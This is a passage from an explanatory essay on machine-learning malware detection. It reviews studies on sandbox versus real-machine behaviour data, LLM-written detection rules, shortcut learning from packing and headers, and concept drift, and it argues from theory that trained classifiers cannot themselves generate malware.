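| Neurlux | 42.5% | 0.953 |
| Quo Vadis | 30.8% | 0.922 |
| Gated convolutional network | 21.5% | 0.888 |

Nebula had detected about 84% of the malware in reports held back from the January collection, at the same false positive rate. Three months of new malware and new harmless software evidently made the task much harder. Quo Vadis outperformed Nebula on a collection that recorded only API calls, detecting 90% of the malware to Nebula's 83%.

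Cleaning the reports greatly reduced the drop in performance between the January and April data. Trizna and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct and is 1 for a perfect detector. F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.75 with the full reports, but only from 0.98 to 0.91 with the cleaned ones. The full reports contained hashes and memory addresses specific to one run, which a network can memorise but which do not help it classify new files.

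Trizna and colleagues also estimated which tokens most influenced the malware verdict. The top token was advapi32, the name of a Windows library that programs use to change services and obtain higher privileges. ReadFile came second. Several other influential tokens were bare numbers, which are harder to connect with anything harmful. Identifying the type of malware was harder than detecting it. The F1 score was 0.85 for backdoors but only 0.13 for keyloggers, which record what people type.

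### From the sandbox to users' machines

Nebula's training and test reports came from the same emulator. An antivirus product on someone's laptop has to judge a program by what it does there, with the owner's files and applications present and the owner using the machine. Kaya, Chen and colleagues measured how much this difference matters in *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (2024).

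Kaya and colleagues obtained about a million records of some 25,000 benign and 900 malicious programs, collected between January and July 2018 from the Windows machines of an antivirus company's customers in more than 100 countries. The company's product recorded the programs' behaviour as they ran because earlier checks had not settled whether they were malicious. The researchers also collected records from two commercial sandboxes for programs from the same period. They trained three kinds of model, one based on counts of short sequences, one on Neurlux and one on Nebula, and tested them on programs that first appeared after the training period.

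| Training records | Test records | Malware detected at a false positive rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Sandbox | about 95% |
| Sandbox | Users' machines | about 17% |
| Users' machines | Users' machines | about 49% |

The results on users' machines come from the simplest model, which counted short sequences. The Nebula-type model detected at most about 14% of the malware after training on sandbox records and 43% after training on users' records. Even these figures may be slightly too high, because Kaya and colleagues had so little malware from users' machines that they chose the models' settings using the test data.

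Changing sandboxes was enough to lower a sequence-counting model's malware detection rate from 95% in the sandbox it had trained on to 61% in the other.

### Why accuracy falls

Part of the gap comes from the choice of programs. Malware that reaches the last stage of an antivirus product has already got past signatures and static classifiers, while research collections also contain many easy cases. Kaya and colleagues tested this by resampling the sandbox test set to match the mix of malware families on users' machines. The detection rate fell from 93% to 63%, although every record still came from a sandbox.

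The benign programs were harder to classify too. Almost 8% of those on users' machines came from Microsoft, and nearly all of these were updates to Windows Defender, its antivirus product. Such updates make sensitive changes to a computer, and a model trained on users' records gave them about two and a half times the average score for a benign program. Unreliable labels also caused errors. Six of the 19 programs from the game platform Roblox in the training data were labeled malicious.

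Programs also behave differently on different machines. Kaya and colleagues measured the difference with a compression-based distance, which is near 0 for almost identical records and near 1 for records with little in common. For programs from the makers of the Opera browser, the average distance was 0.05 within one sandbox and 0.69 between users' machines. For the WannaCry ransomware, it was 0.16 and 0.44. On users' machines, the Roblox launcher either downloaded game files or started a game. In one sandbox, it created a log file and stopped, probably because it had no internet connection. It did not start a game in either sandbox.

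Some of the clues in sandbox records came from the sandbox itself. In one sandbox's records, a file name containing "Spotify" appeared for 3% of programs, all malicious. On users' machines, it appeared for 0.2% of programs, none malicious. Kaya and colleagues found more than 100 such clues and attributed them to the sandboxes' settings and installed applications. A sandbox-trained model also gave the shortest records higher scores. That works in a sandbox, where malware often stops as soon as it detects monitoring, but short records were not especially suspicious on users' machines.

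Kaya and colleagues matched the training data to the malware families found on users' machines, gave disputed files a label between 0 and 1, and trained the network to represent different records of the same program similarly. Together these changes raised detection from 17% to 22% for models trained in sandboxes and from 49% to 52% for models trained on users' machines.

An antivirus company could probably detect more malware with more training data. When Kaya and colleagues trained on a quarter, half and all of their users' records, detection rose from 35% to 41% to 46%. They doubted that more data alone would close the gap. Their records came from a single company and are now eight years old.

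A detection rate of 17% is too low for a product but far above the 1% that random guessing would achieve. The 49% figure applies only to programs that had got past earlier checks. If those checks caught 95% of all malware and a dynamic classifier caught 49% of the rest, together they would catch about 97.5%.

### Detection rules written by a language model

The most direct follow-up, *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026), addresses the misleading clues and the loss of accuracy over time. Gemini 3 Pro, a large language model from Google, was simply asked to judge sandbox reports on 500 malicious and 500 benign programs. It caught 96.2% of the malware but flagged 8.8% of the benign programs. One of the wrongly flagged programs had changed the computer's internet proxy settings, which is unusual but not necessarily harmful.

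Saul and colleagues then asked Gemini to turn the suspicious behaviour in 4,307 malware reports into detection rules. It wrote 13,998. They ran the rules on 7,006 benign programs and discarded any that flagged even one, along with those that did not work properly. They discarded the proxy rule, which flagged 158 benign programs, and kept 8,648 others. By themselves, the remaining rules detected 94.2% of later malware at a false positive rate of 1.6%.

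Trident takes a majority vote among the rules, boosted trees that use static features, and Gemini's own judgement. It detected 96.4% of malware at a false positive rate of 0.03%, while the trees alone detected 93.6% at 0.10%. After a year, the trees' F1 score had dropped from 0.975 to 0.91, but Trident's was the same as at the start. Saul and colleagues suggest that malware authors can easily alter a file's static features but are slower to invent new ways of attacking. They also suggest that a language model can recognise Spotify as a music service and won't mistake it for a sign of malware.

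Neurlux and two simpler models used the same behaviour reports and did lose accuracy over the year, so behavioural data alone does not prevent concept drift. Because the malware was from 2019 and 2020, Gemini's training data might have included information about it. Saul and colleagues checked this by writing new rules from 2026 malware, which caught 93.9% of 589 other samples from that year. This makes memorisation an unlikely explanation, but the check did not include malware from a later period.

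Most of the malware the rules missed left very short reports, sometimes because it crashed or detected the sandbox. Every report in the study came from a sandbox, so Trident's results do not show that the gap Kaya and colleagues found has closed.

### Learning from behaviour without the code

A record of what a program does is closer to what makes it malicious than byte statistics are. The record can show the program encrypting someone's documents, which is harmful, while high entropy is harmless in itself. Nebula and the models that Kaya and colleagues tested can use this record, but they still output only a score.

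These classifiers may never receive the code that produced the behaviour. Kaya and colleagues did not have the programs behind the records from users' machines, and could find fewer than 10% of them in public sources. The models trained on those records learned to detect malware from logs of its behaviour, which are attack artifacts but not attack code. A classifier can therefore detect attacks without being able to write them, and some classifiers need no attack code in their training data.

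MtNet is a less clear case, because a few of the items recovered from memory were fragments of code. A skilled programmer could also study a detailed log and write a program that does what the log records.

Trident's finished rules are a better example for the argument than Trident as a whole, because they can only check a report for certain behaviour, even though a generative model wrote them. The whole system is a poor example because it includes a language model that can write programs.

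Trizna and colleagues also tried an experimental version of Nebula that first learned to predict the next token in unlabelled reports, as a language model does. It then trained on labels for only 20% of the data, and its detection rate came within about three percentage points of that of a version trained on all the labels. The first stage trained the network to generate malware reports one token at a time, but these reports only list actions and cannot carry them out. After the second stage, the network output a score again.

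## Why a trained classifier cannot write malware

Step 2 of the argument, that malware classifiers cannot produce malware, has so far rested on the fact that they output a number between 0 and 1, not a program. A sceptic could reply that this limit is superficial, because training on millions of malicious files might leave detailed information about malware inside the classifier. Someone might extract that information by running the classifier backwards or connecting it to a system that writes code. How much they could extract depends on what the classifier learns and how much of each file it receives.

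### Discriminative and generative learning

Most of the classifiers described so far use discriminative learning, which estimates p(label | file), the probability of a label given a file. Generative learning estimates p(file | label), the probability of each possible file given a label. Anyone who could draw files at random from p(file | malicious) would have a malware generator. Bayes' rule connects the two quantities:

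p(file | malicious) = p(malicious | file) × p(file) / p(malicious)

A perfect classifier gives p(malicious | file). The share of files that are malicious, p(malicious), is a single number and fairly easy to estimate. A generator would also need p(file), the probability of coming across each possible file. This probability is practically zero for a random string of bytes and higher for a program that someone has compiled and distributed, so estimating it would require learning most of what a generator needs to know about how programs fit together. Training a discriminative classifier does not involve estimating p(file).

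Suppose a classifier gives a score of 1 to both working malware and corrupted copies that no longer run, and 0 to ordinary programs. Two collections contain different numbers of these corrupted copies, all labeled malicious.

| Kind of file | Score | Share of collection A | Share of A's malicious files | Share of collection B | Share of B's malicious files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working malware | 1 | 50% | 100% | 1% | 2% |
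| Corrupted malware | 1 | 0% | 0% | 49% | 98% |
| Ordinary programs | 0 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |

The classifier makes no mistakes on either collection. But a generator that imitated the malicious files in A would always produce working malware, while one that imitated those in B would succeed one time in 50. The classifier's scores are the same in both cases, so they cannot be used to tell which generator is right.

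Designers deliberately leave p(file) out of what the classifier learns. Vladimir Vapnik, one of the founders of statistical learning theory, advised against solving a more general problem as a step towards a specific one. Tewari (2025), in *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?*, notes that Vapnik listed classification and density estimation, which means estimating how probable each possible example is, as separate learning problems. On Vapnik's advice, someone who only wants to separate malicious files from benign ones should learn the boundary between them without first estimating p(file).

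The advice has exceptions, because a generative classifier can be the better choice when training examples are scarce. Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, compared logistic regression, a discriminative method that adds up weighted features, with naive Bayes, the generative method that Schultz and colleagues had used on malware. With enough data, logistic regression has the lower error, but naive Bayes may approach its own, higher final error with far fewer examples. Experiments on 15 datasets broadly fitted this pattern, according to lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Xue and Titterington, in *Comment on "On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers"*, found the pattern less reliable in further experiments and simulations. Malware researchers usually have enough data for the discriminative approach, since EMBER2024 alone has 2.6 million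 training files.

### How much of a file reaches the classifier

The detector in EMBER2024 receives a vector of 2,568 numbers computed from a file, not the file itself. A 1 MB file (1,048,576 bytes) contains 8,388,608 bits. If each number takes up 32 bits, the vector contains 82,176 bits, about 1% as many. There are 2^8,388,608 possible files of that size and at most 2^82,176 possible vectors, so each vector corresponds on average to at least 2^8,306,432 files, a number with about 2.5 million digits.

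The byte histogram, for example, loses the order of the bytes. The letters o, p, s and t can be arranged in 24 orders, and only six of these are English words (opts, post, pots, spot, stop and tops). A histogram of a million bytes fits vastly more orders, and hardly any of them would run. The rest of the EMBER vector narrows the possibilities and includes some signs that a file is well formed, such as an absence of parser warnings, but a program with flawless headers can still crash on its first instruction.

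Counting therefore shows that nobody can reliably reconstruct a file from its vector alone, but the vector may still be useful to someone who has other information. Almost all possible files are meaningless, and real programs are so rare among them that a vector may well match only one program ever written. A 256-bit hash is much smaller than the vector and still identifies a file for practical purposes. Joyce and colleagues withhold the original files in EMBER2024 but publish code that lets anyone with a VirusTotal access key download them. The hash identifies the file to download, and VirusTotal supplies the malware itself.

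The vector's limited size only partly explains why the detector cannot write malware. The vector holds 82,176 bits, or about 10 KB, and programmers and language models often write working programs from shorter requests. The detector also has no means of turning a description into code, and training it to separate two classes does not give it one.

Networks that read raw bytes are a harder case because they receive the file itself, up to two million bytes of it in MalConv. MalConv loses information inside the network, where max-pooling keeps only each filter's highest output, leaving 128 numbers, or 4,096 bits at 32 bits each. This limits what MalConv retains about the file it is currently reading, but its weights could still hold traces of the files it was trained on. It has about a million weights, which take up roughly 4 MB at 32 bits each. That is certainly too small to hold all 400,000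 files in the smaller of MalConv's two training sets, but size alone cannot rule out that the weights hold fragments of a few.

### A classifier as an energy-based model

*Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2019), a well-known paper on image classifiers, claims there is "a generative model hidden within every standard discriminative model". This seems to contradict the distinction between discriminative and generative learning.

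An energy-based model gives every possible input x a number E(x), called its energy, and treats inputs with low energy as probable:

p(x) = e^(−E(x)) / Z

Dividing by Z, the sum of e^(−E(x)) over all possible inputs, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Almost any function that turns an input into a number can serve as E, and a classifier contains such functions. A network with two classes typically computes two numbers called logits, a for malicious and b for benign, and converts them into a probability with the formula p(malicious | x) = e^a / (e^a + e^b). Grathwohl and colleagues use the same logits to define p(x) as (e^a + e^b) / Z, without changing the network.

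If a file's logits a and b are 2 and 0, its probability of being malicious is 0.88 and the sum e^a + e^b is 8.39. If they are 7 and 5, the probability is still 0.88, because it depends only on the difference between the logits. But the sum is now about 1,245, so the file is 148 times as probable under the hidden generative model. Ordinary classifier training depends only on the probability that a file is malicious, so it does not push the sum towards the true frequency of files. The generative model exists as a formula, but there is no reason to expect its probabilities to be right. Many malware detectors compute a single score instead of two logits. This score fixes only the difference a − b, so the sum is undefined until someone chooses a value for one of the logits.

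To get a working generator, Grathwohl and colleagues had to train one. They split the objective into two parts:

log p(x, y) = log p(x) + log p(y | x)

Here y is the label, and the last term is the usual classification objective. The term log p(x) needs a sampler, which starts from random noise and repeatedly takes a small step towards lower energy, adding a little noise each time. Training lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of the sampler's images until the two become hard to distinguish. *Versatile Energy-Based Probabilistic Models for High Energy Physics* (2023) later used the same split in particle physics, again with a separate training objective for p(x).

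The method works well on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The combined model classified 92.9% of the images correctly, and an ordinary classifier 95.8%. Its generated images scored slightly better than a dedicated generator's on one common measure of quality (8.76 against 8.59) and clearly worse on another (38.4 against 25.5, where lower is better).

The classifier contributes the network design and the usual training on labels. The objective for p(x) and the sampler are added to it. A developer who added both and trained on malicious programs would have a generative model of malware, no longer just a classifier.

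### Running a classifier backwards

Model inversion, which requires no generative training, starts from an arbitrary input and changes it step by step to raise the classifier's score for a chosen class. The term usually refers to privacy attacks, such as reconstructing someone's face from a face-recognition system, but the same procedure might seem to offer a way to get malware out of a malware classifier.

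Something close to this works with images. Grathwohl and colleagues cite work showing that some classifiers can be used to generate convincing images, fill in missing parts of a picture and turn an image of one class into another. These classifiers had extra training to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to cause errors. They are a stronger objection than the energy-based model because they were still trained to classify. The search procedure comes from outside the classifier, but it is generic and contains no information about what a dog looks like, so that information has to come from the classifier. A classifier's weights can therefore hold much of what is needed to produce new examples, and the division between discriminative and generative learning is less strict in practice than Bayes' rule might suggest.

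Malware classifiers are much less promising for this purpose. In the earlier example with two decision trees, every unsigned file without a debug path scored 0.88, the highest possible score. Inverting that classifier gives only "no signature, no debug path", which fits a program that prints "hello" as well as it fits ransomware. Kaya and colleagues studied a sandbox-trained model that gave higher scores to short behaviour records, so a search for a high score might lead to a program that stops at once.

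Real classifiers use more features than the two-tree example, but inverting the EMBER2024 detector would still give only a feature vector, and someone would then have to find a working file that matches it. Inverting MalConv would give bytes, but its score depends on at most 128 windows of the file, one for each filter, and max-pooling discards their positions. At best, the result would be a set of 500-byte fragments with no information about how to connect them.

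Programs also tolerate errors less well than images do, and a few wrong bytes can keep one from starting. Inverting a better malware classifier might still produce something that runs, but that would be surprising, because the classifier's training never tests whether an altered file still works.

### Generative adversarial networks

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a classifier guides another network during training. Tewari describes a generator, which turns random numbers into an example such as an image, and a discriminator, the classifier that estimates the probability that an example is real. Developers train the discriminator to separate real examples from generated ones, and the generator to make its examples harder to distinguish from real ones.

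For a given example, the ideal discriminator's score is

D = p_real / (p_real + p_generated)

where p_real is the example's probability among real data and p_generated is its probability among the generator's outputs. If an image is three times as common among real data as among generated data, D is 0.75, and the generator should produce such images more often. If the generator matches the real data perfectly, D is 0.5 for everything.

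In a standard generative adversarial network (GAN), the generator never receives a real example. It learns about real data only from how the discriminator's score changes with its outputs. The discriminator is a classifier, so GANs show that a classifier's score can be useful for generation.

In a generative adversarial network, the discriminator can guide the generator because it keeps training on the generator's latest output, so its scores reflect the generator's current errors. A finished malware classifier has been trained to separate malware from ordinary software, but not from failed imitations of malware, so a generator trained against it could score well by copying a few superficial features. Even in an adversarial network, the ability to generate is in the generator, which works without the discriminator once trained. After ideal training, the discriminator gives every example 0.5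 and can no longer tell real examples from generated ones.

A classifier's score can also guide changes to existing malware, but in that case someone has already supplied the attack.

### When evaluating is easier than generating

In principle, a simpler way to turn a test into a generator is to try files at random and keep any that pass. Theorists have studied, in an abstract form, whether a cleverer version of this is computationally feasible.

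*On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions* (Kearns, Mansour and colleagues, 1994) defines two kinds of program that someone might want to learn from examples. An evaluator takes a string of bits and returns its probability under a distribution. A generator takes random bits and returns a string drawn from that distribution. An evaluator for malicious files would be much more informative than a malware classifier, because it would give p(file | malicious) directly.

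Tewari explains that, with unlimited computing power, an evaluator and a generator can each be built from the other. One way to turn an evaluator into a generator is to propose strings at random and accept each with a chance proportional to the probability the evaluator gives it. This is easy for three-bit strings, since there are only eight. For a 1 MB file there are 2^8,388,608 candidates, and almost every proposal would be rejected.

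Kearns and colleagues found a case in which generating an output is easier than calculating its probability. Their example is a set of OR gates, each of which outputs 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1. Feeding random bits, like coin flips, into the gates generates an output. Finding the probability of a given output requires counting the combinations of flips that produce it. With three coins, one gate connected to coins 1 and 2 and another connected to coins 2 and 3, both gates output 1 in five of the eight combinations. With hundreds of coins and gates of three or more inputs, no efficient method exists for calculating this probability, under a standard assumption in complexity theory. Yet Kearns and colleagues gave an efficient method for learning the generator from its outputs, provided that each gate has only a few inputs.

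In *Evaluation May Be Easier Than Generation*, Naor (1996) used a cryptographic assumption to construct a class of distributions for which a learner can efficiently find an evaluator, but cannot feasibly find a generator that even approximates the distribution. According to Tewari, anyone can compute the probability of any outcome from public information, but generating new valid outcomes requires inverting a cryptographic function, which is thought to be infeasible without a secret key.

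Digital signatures show how it is possible to detect something without being able to produce it. Suppose a source picks a random n-bit message and attaches the only valid signature for it. Each correctly signed message has probability 1/2^n, and any other combination has probability zero. Anyone with the public key can compute this probability by checking the signature. But generating a new signed message without the secret key means forging a signature, which a secure scheme makes infeasible no matter how many signed messages the forger has seen.

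Nobody has proved the assumption behind such schemes. It would fail if P = NP, that is, if a computer could efficiently solve every problem whose solutions it can efficiently check. Xiao illustrates this with music in *Learning to create is as hard as learning to appreciate*. If P = NP and an efficient test could recognise pleasing music, an efficient program could also find pieces that pass it. Most computer scientists believe that P does not equal NP.

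A more important limit is that Naor designed his distributions to have this property. Malware has no comparable secret key, and people write new malware all the time, so his theorem is not evidence that malware is hard to generate. It disproves the general claim that anyone who can compute an example's exact probability can also feasibly produce such examples. A weaker result would be enough for the argument about malware classifiers, because they provide only a verdict or a score.

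Xiao compared learning to label new examples from labelled ones ("learning to appreciate") with learning to produce new examples similar to unlabelled ones ("learning to create"). Xiao proved that if learning to appreciate is hard, learning to create is hard too, which fits the common intuition that judging art is easier than making it. The theorem applies when the class of possible patterns includes everything that reasonably small circuits can compute, and it covers data that some efficient program could have generated.

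Under standard cryptographic assumptions, Xiao found narrower classes in which creating is easy and appreciating is hard. *A Quantum/Classical Example Oracle Separation for Making Things Up* (2026) constructs another, using one-way permutations, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Prime numbers illustrate the idea. Anyone can multiply two large primes and label the product with the last digit of the smaller one, but labelling a product that someone else made requires finding its factors, which nobody knows how to do efficiently on ordinary computers.

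Tewari describes another setting, from Kleinberg and Mullainathan, in which generation is the easier task. An adversary picks an infinite set of strings from a known list of such sets and reveals its members one at a time. After each one, the learner must produce a string it has not yet been shown. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a learner can always reach a point after which all its strings belong to the set, even when no learner could work out which set the adversary picked. The learner can stick to a narrow range of safe answers because it does not have to cover the whole set. By analogy, making one more variant of a known virus may be easier than recognising every virus.

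Neither the ability to detect malware nor the ability to write it guarantees the other, and the standard theory of classification does not assume otherwise. Blanc, Koch and colleagues point out that the usual definition of learning requires a learner to succeed even on data that no efficient program could generate.

### Scores for whole files and for beginnings

Unlike a trained classifier, a language model can both evaluate text and generate it. Multiplying the probabilities it assigns to each successive token gives the probability of the whole text, and sampling from those probabilities one token at a time produces new text. Tewari lists language models among the few kinds of model that support both tasks.

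A model that writes a 1 MB file one byte at a time computes a probability for each of 256 possible bytes at each of 1,048,576 positions. That is about 268 million probabilities, which a computer can manage. A malware classifier scores complete files. Its score for the first ten bytes of a file would not be the probability that those bytes lead to working malware, so it would be a poor guide to choosing the eleventh. A search using the classifier would therefore have to compare whole files, and there are far too many of them.

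A language model needs no such search. If its probabilities for malicious code are accurate, sampling from them is enough to write some.

### "Of its own"

A malware classifier cannot produce attacks on its own, but it could contribute to a system that does. Image classifiers can supply much of the information needed to generate images, and a GAN's generator learns about real data entirely through a classifier. To produce malware, the classifier would need at least a search procedure or a generator, and probably also a source of information about how to write code that runs.

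Step 3 still holds with this qualification, because the claim it denies is about the detector itself, not everything someone could build with it. But the qualification matters to anyone deciding whether to publish a classifier, because the risk depends on what other people could combine it with. A score is more useful to someone who already has a capable program generator than to someone who has none.

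## Whether the classifier recognises attacks or only their traces

The argument's first step is that some trained classifiers detect malware well. The evidence so far is scores on labelled files, but a classifier can score well without responding to anything harmful. For example, malware authors pack their programs more often than other developers do, so a tool that flagged every packed file would catch a lot of malware, though few people would say it recognised attacks.

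### Shortcut learning

Shortcut learning happens when a model relies on a feature that accompanies the right answer in its training data but isn't a reliable sign of it elsewhere. Training doesn't prevent this, because the algorithm keeps any feature that reduces error. For example, in one of the sandboxes that Kaya and colleagues used, treating "Spotify" in a file name as a sign of malware would have made a classifier slightly more accurate.

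An ordinary test set will not expose a shortcut, because files collected the same way as the training files usually contain it too. Researchers can instead trace which parts of a file influence the score, or test the classifier on files in which the suspected shortcut no longer predicts the label.

Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries*, traced the influences on MalConv, the network that reads raw bytes. Their method, integrated gradients, compares a file x with a neutral baseline b and gives each input i a share of the credit for the score:

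credit for input i = (x_i − b_i) × (average slope of the score for input i on the way from b to x)

The slope is how much the score changes when the input changes slightly. Suppose a score rises steadily from 0 to 1 as an input goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. In a file where the input is 2, the slope is zero, which wrongly suggests that the input has no influence. But the average slope between 0 and 2 is 0.5, and multiplying it by the input's value of 2 credits the input with the full score of 1. The credits for all the inputs add up to the difference between the file's score and the baseline's.

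Demetrio and colleagues used an empty file as their baseline instead of a file full of zeros, which MalConv rated 20% likely to be malware. In their example of a malicious program, the headers received more credit than the code or the data. Some of that credit went to the DOS header, a relic from which current versions of Windows read only two values. The rest of the DOS header has no bearing on whether a program is harmful, though fields in other headers can be informative, such as those that mark which sections a program may write to. Demetrio and colleagues concluded that MalConv may have learned a "spurious correlation" between labels and the way headers are formed.

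In their abstract, they go further and claim that MalConv learns nothing meaningful from the code and data sections. Their results contradict this, since the code section also strongly influenced the score, much as Raff and colleagues had found in 2017. Both findings are old and concern a single design, but they show that a network can take a whole program as input and still base much of its score on parts other than the code and data.

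### Packing mistaken for malice

Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues (2020), in *When Malware is Packin’ Heat*, tested whether classifiers use packing as a shortcut for identifying malware. In data from an antivirus company, at least 75% of malicious programs were packed, but so were up to half of the benign ones. The researchers assembled 50,724 Windows programs, established which were packed, and then repacked the programs with nine widely available packers so that they could vary the packing and the label separately. Their main classifier was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees.

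A classifier trained on packed malware and unpacked benign programs wrongly flagged 2.64% of new unpacked benign programs and 23.40% of packed benign ones. In a more extreme test with nine packers, all the benign training programs were packed with four of them and all the malware with the other five. The test files reversed this arrangement. The classifier had learned to identify packers and almost nothing else, so its accuracy was between 0.01% and 12.57%, depending on how the packers were divided, whereas guessing would have given 50%.

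The classifier did better when it was trained only on packed programs, with every packer equally common in both classes so that the choice of packer did not predict the label. It then wrongly flagged 12.24% of benign programs and missed 11.16% of malware. Packers leave parts of a program unchanged, and these parts help with classification even when they have nothing to do with harm. One useful clue was the header of a CAB archive, a Windows format for compressed files, which appeared in about 39% of the benign programs and 4% of the malicious ones.

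To remove such leftovers, Aghakhani and colleagues wrote a packer that encrypts the entire original program. The classifier was still 72.67% accurate on programs packed this way, using file size and entropy, because the benign programs in the collection were larger. When the researchers excluded those two features and chose the others from a balanced set of files, accuracy dropped to 50%.

Commercial products had a similar problem. Aghakhani and colleagues packed 613 programs that come with Windows 10, using a packer that legitimate software companies also use, and submitted them to VirusTotal. At least five of its six machine-learning engines flagged 553 of the programs as malicious.

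Later results were more favourable. Dambra, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Windows Malware Classification*, trained random forests on 670 malware families with 100 files each. They found practically no relation between how often a family was packed and how well a static classifier did on it. The correlation was 0.015, where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. If packing hid malware from the classifier, it would be expected to do worse on families that are packed more often. This doesn't contradict the 2020 study, which was mostly about false alarms on packed benign programs.

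Packing did change which features the classifier relied on. Short byte sequences accounted for 49% of total feature importance on unpacked files and 62% on packed ones, while the share of machine instructions fell from 23% to 8%. Dambra and colleagues suggest that the byte sequences may work like signatures. If so, the classifier partly automates the signature writing that antivirus companies did by hand before machine learning, which is useful but has little to do with understanding attacks. Eljamal and Hendawi's 2026 transformer also still raised false alarms on many benign files with high entropy.

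### Concept drift and evasive malware

A shortcut does no harm as long as it works, but concept drift can stop it from working. Attackers may write malware with features absent from the classifier's training data. The link between familiar features and malware can also change. Suppose that half of all files are malicious, and that 75% of malicious files and 10% of benign files are packed. Then 88% of packed files are malicious. If legitimate developers take up packing and the 10% rises to 50%, only 60% of packed files are malicious, even though the malware has not changed.

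The EMBER2024 detector still performed well on files up to 12 weeks newer than its training data. Joyce and colleagues think this is because it handles new versions of known families well. They also tested it on two harder groups: 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product on VirusTotal missed at first, and 2,709 files from 75 families absent from the training set. They added the 303,000 benign test files to each group.

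With so few malicious files, the ROC AUC can be high even when most alarms are false, so the precision-recall curve is more informative. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the detection rate. The area under this curve, PR AUC, is roughly the average of the precision measured each time lowering the threshold catches another malicious file.

The nine files used earlier to explain the ROC curve can also illustrate the precision-recall (PR) curve. The malicious files scored 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.30, and the benign ones 0.80, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. Catching the first two malicious files causes no false alarms, so precision is 1 for both. Catching the third causes one false alarm, which lowers precision to 3/4, and catching the fourth brings the total to two, which lowers it to 4/6. The average of the four precisions is the PR AUC. Here it is 0.85, which happens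 to equal the ROC AUC. If there were ten copies of each benign file, the ROC AUC would still be 0.85, but the four precisions would be 1, 1, 3/13 and 4/24, and the PR AUC would fall to 0.60.

On the evasive files, the detector trained on all formats had a PR AUC of 0.5722. Random scoring would give about 0.02, because only 2% of the files in this test were malicious. Its PR AUC on the ordinary test set was 0.9971, but half of those files were malicious, so some of the drop comes from the change in proportions. The ROC AUC, which doesn't depend on the proportions, fell from 0.9969 to 0.9542. This means a randomly chosen benign file outscored a randomly chosen malicious one 4.6% of the time instead of 0.3%.

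Drift probably explains little of this, because the evasive files come from all 64 weeks of the collection and the training set covers 52 of them. Joyce and colleagues chose these files because existing products had missed them, and their own detector also had trouble with many of them.

The classifier did better on new malware families than on evasive files, with a PR AUC of 0.8992, even though malicious files were less than half as common in this test. Joyce and colleagues conclude that performance "clearly degrades" on new families. They are probably right, but they give no ROC AUC for this test, so it is hard to know how much of the fall from 0.9971 is due to the malware being unfamiliar and how much to it being rarer.

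Dambra and colleagues ran a larger test, with 18,000 files from 1,500 families that were not in their classifiers' training data. All the files were malicious, so the figures below are detection rates and do not cover false alarms.

| Features | Families in the training data | New families |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 95.7% | 81.5% |
| Behaviour in a sandbox | 89.2% | 89.8% |
| Both | 93.4% | 90.8% |

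The static classifier lost about 14 percentage points, while the behavioural one did not lose any. This is consistent with new malware looking different from old malware but doing similar things. However, in a second test on 16,500 other malicious files, which antivirus products had given only generic names, the static classifier detected 94.3% and the behavioural one 80.5%.

The variety of the training data also mattered. The static classifier detected only 55.6% of malware from new families when it had trained on 70 families instead of 670. When it trains on few families, a classifier can apparently rely on features peculiar to them, whereas features shared by hundreds of families are more likely to appear in a new one.

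### Verdicts, names and explanations

Recognising malware can mean at least three things: classifying code as malicious or benign, naming its family or type of behaviour (such as ransomware), and, most demanding, explaining what the code does and why that is harmful. The evidence above concerns classifying code as malicious or benign, and static classifiers are much worse at naming the family or behaviour.

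Joyce and colleagues trained a classifier to choose among 2,358 families, and it named the right one for 67.97% of the test files. That is impressive with so many options, but the classifier did much better on common families than on rare ones. Twelve families account for about a third of the malware in EMBER2024, while 3,124 families have five files or fewer. The classifier's macro-averaged F1 score, which gives every family the same weight, was only 0.4371.

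They also trained classifiers to predict other tags, such as the packer used or the group behind an attack. The table gives macro averages for all the naming tasks.

| What the classifier names | Number of labels | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 2,358 | 0.5670 | 0.3980 | 0.4371 |
| Behaviour | 92 | 0.0981 | 0.5254 | 0.1345 |
| File property | 20 | 0.3037 | 0.5328 | 0.3451 |
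| Packer | 32 | 0.2066 | 0.6722 | 0.2525 |
| Vulnerability exploited | 46 | 0.5038 | 0.6570 | 0.5102 |
| Group responsible | 6 | 0.7588 | 0.5488 | 0.5823 |

Behaviour has the worst F1 score, 0.1345. Averaged over the 92 behaviour tags, less than 10% of the classifier's positive predictions were correct. Joyce and colleagues attribute the poor results partly to the difficulty of the tasks and partly to a shortage of examples for many tags. More data might therefore help, but the feature vector includes very little about what the instructions do, so a classifier is unlikely to infer behaviour from it reliably.

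A classifier can also detect malware without having the information needed to identify its family. Dambra and colleagues found that changes to the Windows registry were among the best evidence for distinguishing malware from harmless programs, but almost useless for telling families apart. Many families probably change the same settings, for example to run again whenever the computer restarts. The study's behavioural classifier detected 94.5% of ransomware, but its F1 score for identifying ransomware families was 0.58.

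A classifier that names malware families certainly still cannot produce malware, since choosing from 2,358 names is no closer to writing a program than choosing between two verdicts. It is less certain that the classifier names families well. It appears to do so for the larger and more common ones, so the existence proof extends to some naming tasks, though it is weaker there than for verdicts.

The proof fails at an earlier point for explanation, because a malware classifier doesn't produce explanations. Integrated gradients can show that certain bytes raised the score, but an analyst still has to work out what those bytes do and whether they matter. A developer could attach a human-written sentence to each detection rule, so that a match on "deletes backups" printed a warning about ransomware. This would provide a modest form of explanation without the ability to write attacks. But it would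 work only for behaviour that somebody had already described, and the understanding would come from the person who wrote the sentence.

### Language models that explain malware

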